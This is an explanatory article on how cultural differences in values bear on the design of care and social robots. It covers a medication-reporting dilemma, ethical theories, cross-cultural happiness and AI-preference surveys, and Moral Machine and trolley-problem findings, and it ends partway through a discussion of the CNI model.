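# Cultural differences in what counts as a good outcome of technology, and what they mean for robots sold worldwide

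## Why one robot may be judged well in one country and badly in another

A social robot works among people and communicates with them, for instance as a carer, a teaching assistant or a guide in a public building. A company may sell the same model in a dozen countries, and its buyers will not all agree on how it should behave. They may disagree about which results of a technology are good, what privacy protects, and what character a helper should have. Makers cannot wait for buyers to agree, because the robot must respond somehow to every situation it meets, and even doing nothing is a choice that some people will think wrong.

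### The medication case

Take a home-care robot that reminds an 82-year-old woman to take her blood-pressure tablets. The robot notices that she has skipped them for three days. She asks it to tell no one. Her son, who lives in another city, pays for the robot.

The woman is fictional, but engineers have worked on similar problems. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a robot whose user acknowledges a reminder and then does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker elsewhere, log it and wait for the next dose, or remind her again, which has the same result as logging if it keeps doing so. It chooses by roughly weighing the user's autonomy, meaning her control over her own life, against her wellbeing. Reporting immediately counts against her autonomy as heavily as disobeying her would. Logging counts in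 favour of it, assuming she meant to miss the dose, and each further reminder counts slightly more against it than the last. The expected harm to her wellbeing grows with the importance of the medicine and the number of doses she has missed in a row, so by the third day the robot may decide to report her.

In South Korea, Kim, Choi and colleagues built Dori, a robot that looks like a teddy bear and carries a medication dispenser (*A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, 2022). They asked 25 nurses and other medical workers and 22 care workers what Dori should do when a man refuses his lunchtime medicine because it makes him sleepy. Both groups opposed giving up at once. Many thought the robot should offer the medicine at least three times and, if the man still refused, record the refusal and notify medical staff or his guardian. The team therefore designed Dori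 to stop after three prompts and send a record to the family and medical staff.

So Dori would tell the son. But Kim and colleagues had assumed that older people share their families' goals, and they had put the dilemma to carers and clinicians, not to frail older people themselves. Their assumption doesn't cover cases like the woman's request, where the older person and her family want different things.

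The case is difficult partly because it raises separate questions that people tend to answer together. The first is which results are good. Lower blood pressure is good for her, and most people would say that deciding for herself what she swallows is good too. Her son's peace of mind may also count. The second is how much each of these is worth, which somebody has to decide before anyone can call one outcome the best.

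Whether the mother should take her tablets is a separate question from who may know about them. A neighbour could think that she should take them and also that they are none of her son's business. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) quotes a care-home resident who was convinced that "if I tell the robot something, it will remain confidential". Families do not always share that expectation. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) notes that older adults and their adult children come into conflict over home-monitoring data, and that these conflicts can hinder adoption of the monitoring. People disagree about whether paying for the robot gives the son a claim on what his mother says to it.

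What a good helper would do also matters, and that includes manner and motive as much as the final decision. One robot might tell the son behind his mother's back. Another might first ask her why she stopped, and warn her that it will have to tell someone if she doesn't start again. Both robots could end up making the same phone call, but few people would think equally well of them.

### Three families of ethical theory

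Moral philosophers have developed three broad approaches to such cases, which *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) describes as the traditional frameworks for discussing the ethics of robots.

Consequentialism judges an act by its outcomes. A consequentialist would compare what is likely to happen if the robot tells the son, stays quiet or continues to remind the woman, including effects that are easy to overlook. For example, if the robot tells the son even once, the woman may never confide in it again, and then nobody will hear about the next problem.

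Duty-based ethics (deontology) holds that people must fulfill duties, such as keeping promises and not deceiving others, even when breaking one would bring a somewhat better result. Here much depends on what the maker told the woman when the robot arrived, and on whether whoever runs a care robot owes her protection as well as discretion. Duties can also conflict. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their simulated robot two rules, never to disobey the user and always to report a dose that the user has acknowledged but not taken, and the robot cannot follow both when the woman makes her request.

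Virtue ethics is based on character. The right action is what an honest, kind person with good practical judgement would do. On this view, people learn such judgement from experience and good examples, and no complete rulebook can replace it. Ramanayake and Nallur point to Buddhist and Confucian versions as well as the Aristotelian one. Aristotle held that a virtue lies between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency, so a good reminder would lie somewhere between nagging and indifference.

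Consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics each apply to results, secrets and helpers. None of these theories belongs to one part of the world. Two convinced consequentialists on the same street can disagree about the tablets because they expect different things to happen or care about different outcomes.

### Four sources of disagreement

If the robot tells the son, customers in one country may praise it while customers in another complain. These opposite reactions can arise in at least four ways, only some of which involve a difference in moral principle.

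People may judge a robot differently because they disagree about its effects. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites a common worry from earlier research that machines will replace human care and leave older people lonelier. Two families might both want a grandmother to have more company, but one expects the robot to give relatives an excuse to stay away, while the other expects its video calls to bring them closer. They will judge the same robot in opposite ways even though they want the same thing for her. In principle, a good study of how often relatives visit could settle their disagreement.

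People who agree on the facts and share the same values may also judge a robot differently because their circumstances differ. In Australian care homes, care workers usually give out the medicines (Garratt, Tolton and colleagues, 2026, *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*), so a resident who refuses a tablet typically does so in front of someone. An alarm from a robot would add little except annoyance. In a private flat, the refusal may go unnoticed unless the robot reports it. Someone who believes that a responsible person should know when a patient stops an important medicine can therefore want a robot to report refusals in the flat but not in the care home.

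Perhaps more often, people share the same values but rank them differently. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* drew on 21 focus groups in which 123 older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK discussed values, starting with autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness, and how to resolve the tensions between them. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference within one country. They described a man who has nearly fallen twice and lets the robot Dori watch him in the bathroom, but not while he undresses. Medical staff leaned towards having the robot stop filming as soon as he orders it to, with an average score of 5.28, while care workers, at 3.82, were more inclined to let it continue. Both groups plainly cared about his safety, and there is no reason to think either was indifferent to his dignity.

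As part of its answer to the bathroom problem, the team had Dori work out the positions of the body's joints from the camera picture and use only those coordinates. This eases the conflict because nobody needs to see an image of the man undressed, but the robot still observes someone who has asked it not to.

Finally, people may start from different basic principles. One person may believe that a mentally competent adult alone should decide what to do with her body and whom to tell about it. Another may believe that a parent's health is by its nature a family matter, so a son has a right to know about his mother's health even if she wants to hide it. Even if they agreed on every medical fact and every detail of the household, the first would consider the robot's message to the son a betrayal, while the second would consider it an ordinary courtesy.

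It is hard to tell whether two people hold different principles or rank the same ones differently, and a survey that only asks "should the robot tell?" cannot show which. A useful test is to ask each side whether the other's consideration counts at all. If the person defending the mother's privacy agrees that the son's worry is a real but weaker reason, the two are probably ranking shared values. If she thinks his worry gives him no claim at all, they disagree about principle. The answer matters to a robot maker because better evidence can settle a disagreement about facts but will not move two people who start from different principles.

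### What people believe and what is right

A descriptive claim is about what people believe or do, while a normative claim is about what is right or what someone ought to do. If nine out of ten people in some country wanted the robot to tell the son, that would be a descriptive fact. A maker could infer from it that telling would be popular there, but not that telling is right. Majorities have approved of many wrongs, and telling the son might wrong the woman even if most people favored it.

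Writers on robots often move quickly from claims about what people expect to claims about how robots should behave. Ramanayake and Nallur, for instance, cite studies in which people's expectations of a robot vary with culture and setting, and take this to suggest that no single behaviour is appropriate everywhere. That conclusion needs a moral premise as well as the studies, and they supply one by saying that imposing a majority's values on a group with a distinct culture can be morally wrong. They apparently mean this premise to apply to every culture, which is consistent with their conclusion because a single principle can call for different behaviour in different places. But the argument depends heavily on the premise, and someone who rejects it could accept all the survey results and still want the same robot everywhere.

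Descriptive facts can still affect what is right. If everyone assumes that a care robot reports to the family, the woman had fair warning when she let it in. But if everyone expects it to keep secrets, as the care-home resident did, the same report breaks a confidence she had good reason to rely on. Moral relativists and ethical pluralists disagree about how far local belief can make an act right. Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to the morality of some culture or person, while pluralists think that several moral outlooks can be reasonable, but not all of them.

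### Culture, country, language and religion

Claims about cultural differences usually rest on comparisons between countries. But a culture consists of the values, norms and practices that a group shares and passes on, and one country can hold many cultures. Arab family caregivers in Israel, for example, live under the same law as their Jewish neighbours, share a language with people in some twenty other countries, and include Muslims, Christians and Druze. A robot that adjusted itself to people in Israel, to Arabic speakers or to Muslims would be adjusting to a different group each time, and none of those groups would match these caregivers.

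Researchers use such stand-ins because they are easy to record. Wang and colleagues recruited only native English speakers in the United States to sample people "with similar cultural norms". This is a reasonable way to narrow a sample, but it still groups a Mormon farmer in Utah with a secular lawyer in Boston. People in different occupations can also disagree, as the care workers and medical staff in South Korea did over the bathroom camera. How well nationality predicts a person's attitudes has to be tested. If a study recorded only people's country, "country" is the accurate word to use when reporting its results.

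*Robot-Friendly Cities* (Loke, 2019) separates a robot's behaviour into three layers: its basic function, the regulations of the place where it works, and social norms. It suggests that robots might download different rules as they move from one area to another. This is straightforward for regulations, because a robot can detect its location. Norms are harder because, as Loke pointed out, a robot that greets people according to their culture must first work out what their culture is, which could mean sorting people by race or origin. A robot could instead ask the woman what she wants, but her answer would not settle what her son is entitled to.

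### How many robots there are, and where they go

These robots are still few, at least in homes. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots (taller than 140 centimetres) in 2025. They also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots. These are minimum figures, because the federation surveyed 238 suppliers and did not scale the results up to the whole industry. The release has no separate total for social robots. The closest category to the woman's robot is robots for care at home, for which IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) recorded 536 sales in 2024. That year, 97% of consumer robots did domestic tasks.

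The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly, although counts vary with the definition. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that China shipped more than 19,000 in the first half of 2026, according to the market-research firm IDC. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report with a figure more than twice as high and a Chinese share of 97%. Not all humanoids will meet the public. Reuters's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) quotes Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, as saying that research institutions and companies gathering data to improve AI models bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025.

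A good part of the robot trade crosses borders, though it is less clear where the robots end up than where they come from. The Chinese maker Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and earned 43.65% of its main-business revenue overseas, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), but that revenue includes its four-legged robots. The Chinese government has proposed limits on "excessive emotional companionship", according to The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026). A company like Unitree designs its robots in China but may sell them to households abroad that mainly want a companion.

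## Good consequences: what kind of good, and for whom

A maker can't stay out of these disagreements by building a robot that does whatever has the best results, because calling a result "the best" means judging what the good consists of, how much of it is enough, whose good counts, over what period, and how the gains should be shared. Two people who disagree on only one of these can still want opposite things from the same robot.

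### The parts of a judgement about outcomes

People disagree about what is good for a person. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain, so if the blood-pressure tablets make the woman dizzy, that counts directly against taking them. Others think it is getting what one wants, so the dizziness matters only if she minds it. This view is hard to apply when wants conflict, and she may want both to skip the tablets and to avoid a stroke. Still others think health, independence or harmony with one's family makes a life better whether or not the person enjoys it or asks for it. These views usually lead to the same choices, so a family can talk about "what's best for her" for years without noticing that they mean different things.

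People can disagree even about a single good, such as autonomy. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on social robots in health care, education and homes, all by researchers in North America and Western Europe. Under "autonomy" they list both the hope that a robot will free people from relying on others and the fear that they will come to depend on the robot. The woman's robot could do both if it spared her a daily phone call from her son but left her unable to keep track of her tablets without it.

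It also matters whose good counts. It might be hers alone, hers and her son's, or that of the family as a unit. If neighbours take turns looking in on her, the community's good may count too. Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot counted only the user's own good, so its calculation would leave out a son's worry.

The period matters because effects change over time. Telling the son probably gets her back on the tablets within a week, but over five years it may teach her to hide them. It isn't obvious which period a robot should plan for when its user is 82.

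Finally, people disagree about how to share gains and losses. Suppose the message would greatly relieve the son and humiliate his mother almost as much. Someone who just adds up gains and losses will approve. Someone who gives more weight to benefits for the worse off may object that the message harms the frail mother and benefits her healthy son. This is a mild form of the question of whether some people may be sacrificed for others.

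### How much happiness people want

Psychologists have measured some of these parts separately. *Happiness Meanders* (Krys, Teyssier and colleagues, 2026) reports data collected from 12,361 people in 48 countries between 2017 and 2019. The questions distinguish whose happiness is being rated from what kind of happiness it is. For example, respondents rated the statement "The conditions of your life are excellent", and then the same statement about their family's life. Some items measured life satisfaction, such as having got the important things one wants. Others measured "interdependent happiness", which includes making other people happy and being about as happy as those around you. Respondents then rated the statements again as they thought an ideal or perfect person would.

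These ideal ratings give a rough measure of how much happiness people think is enough. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, combined ideal ratings of life satisfaction from the same project with those from an older survey, covering 19,986 people in 66 countries. In the newer survey, 97% of respondents put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15% put it at the maximum. In Germany 86% and in Iceland 84% thought the ideal person would be at least "very happy", while in Japan, Ghana, Nigeria, Pakistan and Bhutan 70% or more set the ideal lower. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The more of these features a country had, the higher its average ideal (a correlation of .51, after allowing for how satisfied people actually were).

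On a nine-point scale, the average ideal was 7.45 in north-western Europe and 6.51 elsewhere. Krys and colleagues report this gap as a Cohen's d of 1.93, meaning that it is almost twice the typical spread of the scores, which is very large by the standards of psychology. But they calculated it from country averages, which vary much less than individual people's answers. Within most of the countries, individual answers have a standard deviation of between 1.3 and 2.2 points. By that measure, the gap is roughly half a standard deviation, and a randomly chosen person from elsewhere would have a higher ideal than a randomly chosen north-western European about a third of the time.

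Krys and colleagues also acknowledge that, when asked to imagine a perfect person, some people may have described what they would like to be and others what they think they ought to be. They note that in Japan satisfaction can conflict with the value placed on constant self-improvement. A Japanese student might therefore give the perfect person a low score for satisfaction without wanting less joy in her own life.

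Still, about a quarter of respondents did not want to be happier, although they were below the top of the scale. A companion robot that treats every quiet evening as a problem to fix would push these people towards a goal they don't have.

### Personal happiness and family happiness

People in both Western and non-Western countries tend to want slightly more happiness for their family than for themselves. In *Family First*, Krys, Yeung and colleagues (2022) used data from 12,819 respondents from the same project in 49 countries, subtracting each person's ideal for personal happiness from their ideal for family happiness. On average, the ideal for family happiness was higher in 48 of the 49 countries, including individualistic ones such as Canada. The average d was 0.20, and for life satisfaction it ranged from −0.02 in Ghana to 0.48 in Taiwan.

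Some of the widest gaps were in East Asia, which gives the guess some support. But the gap in favor of family was larger in Canada than in Saudi Arabia or Indonesia, and standard measures of individualism did not predict its size. A better predictor was relational mobility, which is how freely people can leave old relationships and form new ones. The gap tended to be larger in countries with lower relational mobility (a correlation of −.45 for life satisfaction, though over only 22 countries). The country someone lived in accounted for about 2% of the variation between individuals, so a robot could infer very little from the woman's nationality about how she ranks her family's happiness against her own.

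Respondents also did not have to give anything up. Someone could think that a perfect person's family would be slightly happier than that person and still refuse to sacrifice their own wishes for their family. The respondents were young, with an average age of 25, and about five in six came from student samples. Many of them probably thought of their parents when they thought of their family, which puts them closer to the son's position than to his mother's.

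### Excitement and calm

People can want the same amount of happiness but want it to feel different. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, studies "ideal affect", the feelings people would like to have rather than those they do have. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 124 datasets covering 31,034 people. In most of them, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they felt states such as excitement and calm, and how much they would ideally like to feel them. Ideal and actual feelings were only moderately related, with correlations below .50 for every type of feeling. Cultural groups differed more in the feelings they wanted than in those they had.

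European Americans valued excitement and similar high-energy states more than East Asian Americans and East Asians did, and this difference held across two decades of data. The findings about calm have been less stable. In 2006, Tsai and two co-authors found that European Americans valued calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did, but European Americans have since come to value it more, and some later studies found the opposite ranking. If a maker had fixed its robots' manner for each market in 2006, its assumptions about American customers would now be outdated.

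Cultures outside the West also differ from one another. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, describes Latin American cultures as valuing excitement over calm because lively expression helps people build relationships there. It describes people in East Asia as wary of excitement because it can damage relationships. A robot that gives enthusiastic reminders to take the morning tablets might therefore seem friendly in São Paulo and tiresome in Kyoto, even if both owners cared most about getting on well with others.

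### Control over AI and connection with it

For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu, Tsai and colleagues asked European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people what they wanted from an imagined future AI. Each respondent read one of six scenarios, such as an AI that manages a home or one that gathers information about people's physical and mental health. Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to have control over the AI and to feel a connection with it, and chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

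| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The groups differed much more over connection than over control. Group membership accounted for 17% of the variation in how much connection mattered to people, but only 5% of the variation for control. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the midpoint of the scale. People could want both, since the two ratings had only a weak negative correlation (−.24). A government's ideal can also differ from its citizens'. Most of the Chinese respondents wanted an AI with feelings, but the Chinese government has proposed limits on excessive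 emotional companionship.

Ge and colleagues explain the differences by how people see themselves. On their account, people who see themselves as part of their surroundings are more comfortable with an AI that influences them. In a pilot study with other participants, European Americans tended to want people to influence their surroundings, while Chinese respondents tended to want the surroundings to influence people. The explanation fits the results, but the Chinese sample was also younger, better off and more male than the American ones. The differences in the results remained after statistical adjustment for age, income, gender and familiarity with AI, though other differences between the samples could still matter.

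The results have two further gaps for the woman and her son. The team pooled the six scenarios, so the averages mix an AI that looks after someone's health with one that checks an assembly line. The team also asked whether "people" should have control, but the main dispute in this household is over which person should have it.

More recently, the meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues greatly strengthened the evidence that cultures differ in their emotional ideals, though it did not deal with AI. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four robots, one each for delivering supplies, helping patients into bed, monitoring vital signs and assisting with walking. Caregivers in all three countries were generally positive, especially about fetching and lifting, but less so about tasks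 that need a lot of personal contact. They wanted humans to keep oversight, and worried about reliability and jobs. Many of these concerns were common to the three countries, but people interpreted and ranked them differently.

What people want from a robot therefore depends on the task as well as the country. Someone could want connection with a robot that keeps her company, but strict control over the same robot when it handles her medicine. Her answer to a question about "AI" in general would average the two preferences.

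### Weighing the goods in the medication case

Suppose the robot in the medication case weighs three goods: the woman's independence, her safety and peace in the family. Her neighbour, sister and grandson agree on the following scores out of ten for how well each option would serve each good over the next month. The scores are invented to show how the choice works.

| What the robot does | Her independence | Her safety | Family peace |
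|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the son today | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Keeps quiet and goes on reminding her | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The neighbour gives independence 50% of the weight, safety 30% and family peace 20%. She multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and gets 4.3 for telling the son and 6.0 for keeping quiet. The sister gives independence 20%, safety 50% and family peace 30%, and gets 5.7 for telling and 4.8 for keeping quiet. They agree on every fact and score, and both want the best outcome, but they want the robot to do opposite things. With these scores, telling the son scores higher whenever three times the weight on safety plus twice the weight on family peace is more than six times the weight on independence. If safety and family peace have equal weight, telling scores higher when independence has less than about 29% of the total.

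The grandson gives independence a weight of 25%, safety 40% and family peace 35%, and he narrowly favours telling, by 5.4 to 5.0. If someone persuaded him that the robot should not consider the family's peace of mind, and he removed that column, he would favour keeping quiet, by 3.6 to 3.3. His choice depends on whose good he counts. The sister would still favour telling without that column, because she is mainly concerned about safety.

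Looking further ahead can reverse the choice even if the weights stay the same. If the sister considers the next year and expects the woman to start hiding her tablets once her son knows, she might cut the safety score for telling from 7 to 3. Telling then scores 3.7 overall, and she agrees with the neighbour. The scores for family peace also hide who benefits and who loses, because they combine the son's relief with his mother's resentment. Anyone who thinks his relief shouldn't offset her resentment would need a separate column for each.

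The robot could also ask the woman why she stopped and warn her that it will tell her son in two days. If this option scores 5 for independence, 6 for safety and 5 for family peace, the neighbour and the sister both rank it second, so some rules for combining outlooks would select it even though neither ranks it first.

### Whether these are means to one shared good

One reply is that people only seem to disagree about what is good, since everyone wants people to be happy, and independence, safety and harmony are different ways of achieving that. Psychologists often make a similar assumption, which Krys and colleagues call the narrow model of well-being. In this model, meaning, harmony and faith count only so far as they make people more satisfied with their lives or improve their feelings.

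Some of the evidence fits this view better than it first appears to. If Brazilians value excitement and Japanese people value calm because these feelings help them get on with others, they share a goal and differ about the means. Krys and colleagues also describe research on people who are averse to happiness, some of whom think that being very happy invites misfortune or is bad for others. These are beliefs about what happiness leads to, so someone who gave them up might well pursue more of it.

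Krys and colleagues propose a broad model as an alternative to the narrow one. In it, happiness is one component of a good life alongside meaning, harmony and spirituality, and people may give up some of one for another. Exhausting work for others, for instance, can make life more meaningful but less happy. They cite earlier research covering 132 countries, in which people in more satisfied countries reported less meaning in life on average. This is weak support for the idea that individuals trade happiness for meaning because, as they warn, a pattern among national averages need not hold for individuals.

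A more direct test is to ask someone whether she would still want a thing if it made her no happier. The woman might say that she would rather decide about her own tablets even if it left her more anxious and less well. If she is sincere, she values independence for more than the happiness it brings. A defender of the narrow model could answer that she would be happier in some deeper sense, but then "happiness" would mean whatever she values most, and a robot could no longer use the claim that everyone wants happiness to decide what to do.

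People mean different things by "happiness". In *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016) found that people in countries with more secular values were more likely to define it in terms of family, relationships, work, living standards and health, while those in countries with more traditional values more often mentioned religion and psychological states. A robot told only to make its owner happy would still have to find out which of these she meant.

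## Choosing between people: who should be spared or helped first

Unlike the robot in the medication case, which looks after one woman, a robot in a care home may look after forty people. If two of them call at once, it could first help the person who called first, the one in more danger, or the one with more years left to live. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a starker conflict for a rescue robot. If only the consequences matter, the robot should go where it can save the most people. But if everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, nobody should lose that chance by being in the smaller group.

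Most cross-cultural research on whom to spare or help first is about driverless cars and runaway trolleys. This is only indirect evidence about care robots, since people who would spare a child in a crash may not want a nurse to see every child first. But it covers many more countries than the research on care robots.

### How the Moral Machine works

The Moral Machine is an online game that a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. In each dilemma, the brakes of a driverless car fail. One picture shows the car staying on course and killing one group, and another shows it swerving and killing a different group. The player clicks on what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions by players in 233 countries and territories.

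The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six describe the potential victims: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their sex, age, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on foot, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Players answer the dilemmas in sessions of 13. The program generates one dilemma entirely at random and two that focus on each of the six attributes of the victims, for instance by setting younger people against older ones. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby, a pregnant woman, an executive and a homeless person. The program also randomizes which group will die if the car does nothing, whether one group is in the car, and who is crossing legally. A typical player sees only a tiny fraction of the roughly 26 million possible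 dilemmas, but because the program varies so many things at random, the team could estimate the influence of each attribute separately.

### How to calculate and read an AMCE

The team measures an attribute's influence by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability of choosing an option when that attribute changes, averaged over all the others. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a much smaller game varies only age and legality, and 100 players answer each of its three dilemmas.

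| Dilemma | Spare the young group | Spare the older group | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the young cross legally | 90 | 10 | +0.80 |
| Both groups cross legally | 75 | 25 | +0.50 |
| Only the older people cross legally | 45 | 55 | −0.10 |

The AMCE for age is the average of the three differences, 0.40, so players are 40 percentage points more likely to spare a young group than an older one. The same answers also give an AMCE for legality. In the two dilemmas where only one group crosses legally, players spare that group 90 and 55 times out of 100, an average of 72.5%. They spare the other group 27.5% of the time, so the AMCE for legality is 0.45.

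Most players spare the older people when only the young are breaking the law, but the average does not show this. The average also depends on how often each kind of dilemma comes up. If only the young were breaking the law in half of the dilemmas, and the other two kinds made up a quarter each, the AMCE for age would fall to about 0.28 even though no player had changed their mind.

In the real game, the AMCE for age was 0.49. Since players always spare one group, this means they spared the young about 74.5% of the time and older people about 25.5% of the time. It does not mean that 49% of players favour the young, or that they value a young life 49% more. The figure also doesn't show whether three-quarters of the players always spared the young or every player did so in three-quarters of the dilemmas.

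The strongest of the nine preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course. Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed an AMCE by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference. For example, men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, but they still favoured them over male ones.

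### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and standardised them, so that each score showed how far the country was above or below the average across countries. A clustering program then repeatedly merged the countries or groups of countries with the most similar scores, producing a tree with three main branches.

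The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories France has governed, so the labels match geography only loosely. Spain is in the Western cluster rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America. The same clusters appeared when the team used only players who had relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation differences probably do not explain them.

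The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. The preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. All three clusters had similar preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people obeying the law over people breaking it.

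These comparisons use standardised scores, which can make small gaps look large. If every country's AMCE for age lay between 0.40 and 0.55, a country at 0.40 would have a very low standardised score even though its people clearly favoured the young. A maker therefore cannot conclude from a country's place in the Eastern cluster alone that people there want a car to spare the old.

Several features of countries were correlated with their answers:

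- **Individualism.** Players in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. Those in more collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for the young, which Awad and colleagues connect with the respect that such cultures give to older people.
- **Rule of law.** Players in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally.
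- **Inequality.** Where incomes were more unequal, players treated characters of high and low status more unequally.

Awad and colleagues did not claim to know the causes, but they suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions tolerate jaywalkers because they are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. If so, some of the disagreement comes from different circumstances rather than different moral principles. Someone who lives beside a six-lane road with no crossing might judge a jaywalker more harshly after moving to a city with a crossing on every corner.

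### The same ranking in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "classic" mode with no cars in it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used it to put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people. In all three, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man intervenes in a way that kills one:

- **Switch.** He can divert the car to a side track, where it will hit one person.
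- **Loop.** He can divert it to a side track that leads back to the five, but one person's body will stop it on the way.
- **Footbridge.** He can push a large person off a bridge into its path, which will slow it down enough to save the five.

On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The ranking was the same in all 42 countries. The death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five, while in Footbridge it is the means of saving them and the man must also use physical force. Loop comes in between because the plan depends on the person's body, as in Footbridge, but nobody has to push anyone. Awad and colleagues think basic features of human thinking explain the shared ranking better than cultural norms do.

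The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied a lot between countries. Some earlier research compared the United States with China or Japan and found a wide gap. The same gap appears in the 42-country data, but the United States is among the most accepting Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least accepting Asian ones, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West.

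The team focused instead on relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, higher mobility was associated with more acceptance in Switch (a correlation of .67), Loop (.56) and Footbridge (.64). These associations remained after the team adjusted for individualism, national income and religiosity. Among the Asian countries alone, the correlations ranged from .83 to .95, but there were only six such countries, judging by the reported significance levels.

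Awad and colleagues suggest that reputation is the explanation. Other research has found that people have less trust in someone who would sacrifice one life to save several. Where friends are hard to replace, it is risky to hold an opinion that puts them off. This is plausible, but the research on trust came from Western societies with high mobility, and nobody had shown that the opinion reduces trust as much elsewhere. One could also have predicted the reverse, since people who can easily change friends have to compete harder to be chosen.

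### Physical force, intention and reluctance to act

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) separately tested two of the differences between Switch and Footbridge. They asked 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate how acceptable a sacrifice was on a nine-point scale. When the sacrifice required physical force, ratings were lower by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.59 in Western ones.

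Earlier American research found that force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence of this in Western countries, mixed evidence in Southern countries and inconclusive evidence in Eastern ones. The inconclusive result doesn't show that the pattern is absent in the East. The main analyses left out about 81% of participants, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. The team had wanted 1,800 people in each cluster for this test but had only 323 in the Eastern one. With everyone included, the Eastern evidence was strong for the trolley dilemmas but not for a similar set about a speedboat.

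The team had also expected force and intention to matter more in collectivistic countries, but found no strong evidence that they did. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, which pooled 57 samples from 23 countries, suggests that other cultural traits may matter more than collectivism. In that analysis, physical force made less difference in countries with strict social norms.

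Another weakness of trolley problems is that saving the larger number always requires someone to act, so a person who refuses may care about the rule against killing or may prefer not to intervene. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review research with the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

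To do this, researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In one example, a hospital director has a patient with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus by giving the patient a medicine whose side effects will kill her, so a norm forbids acting. In the other two, the director can save the patient by sending her home for treatment, which may spread the virus, so a norm calls for acting. In one version of each pair, the virus kills children and old people, and in the other it only gives them stomach cramps. This difference determines whether acting does more good than harm.

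Suppose that people choose to act at the following invented rates.

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | 36% | 16% |
| A norm calls for acting | 76% | 56% |

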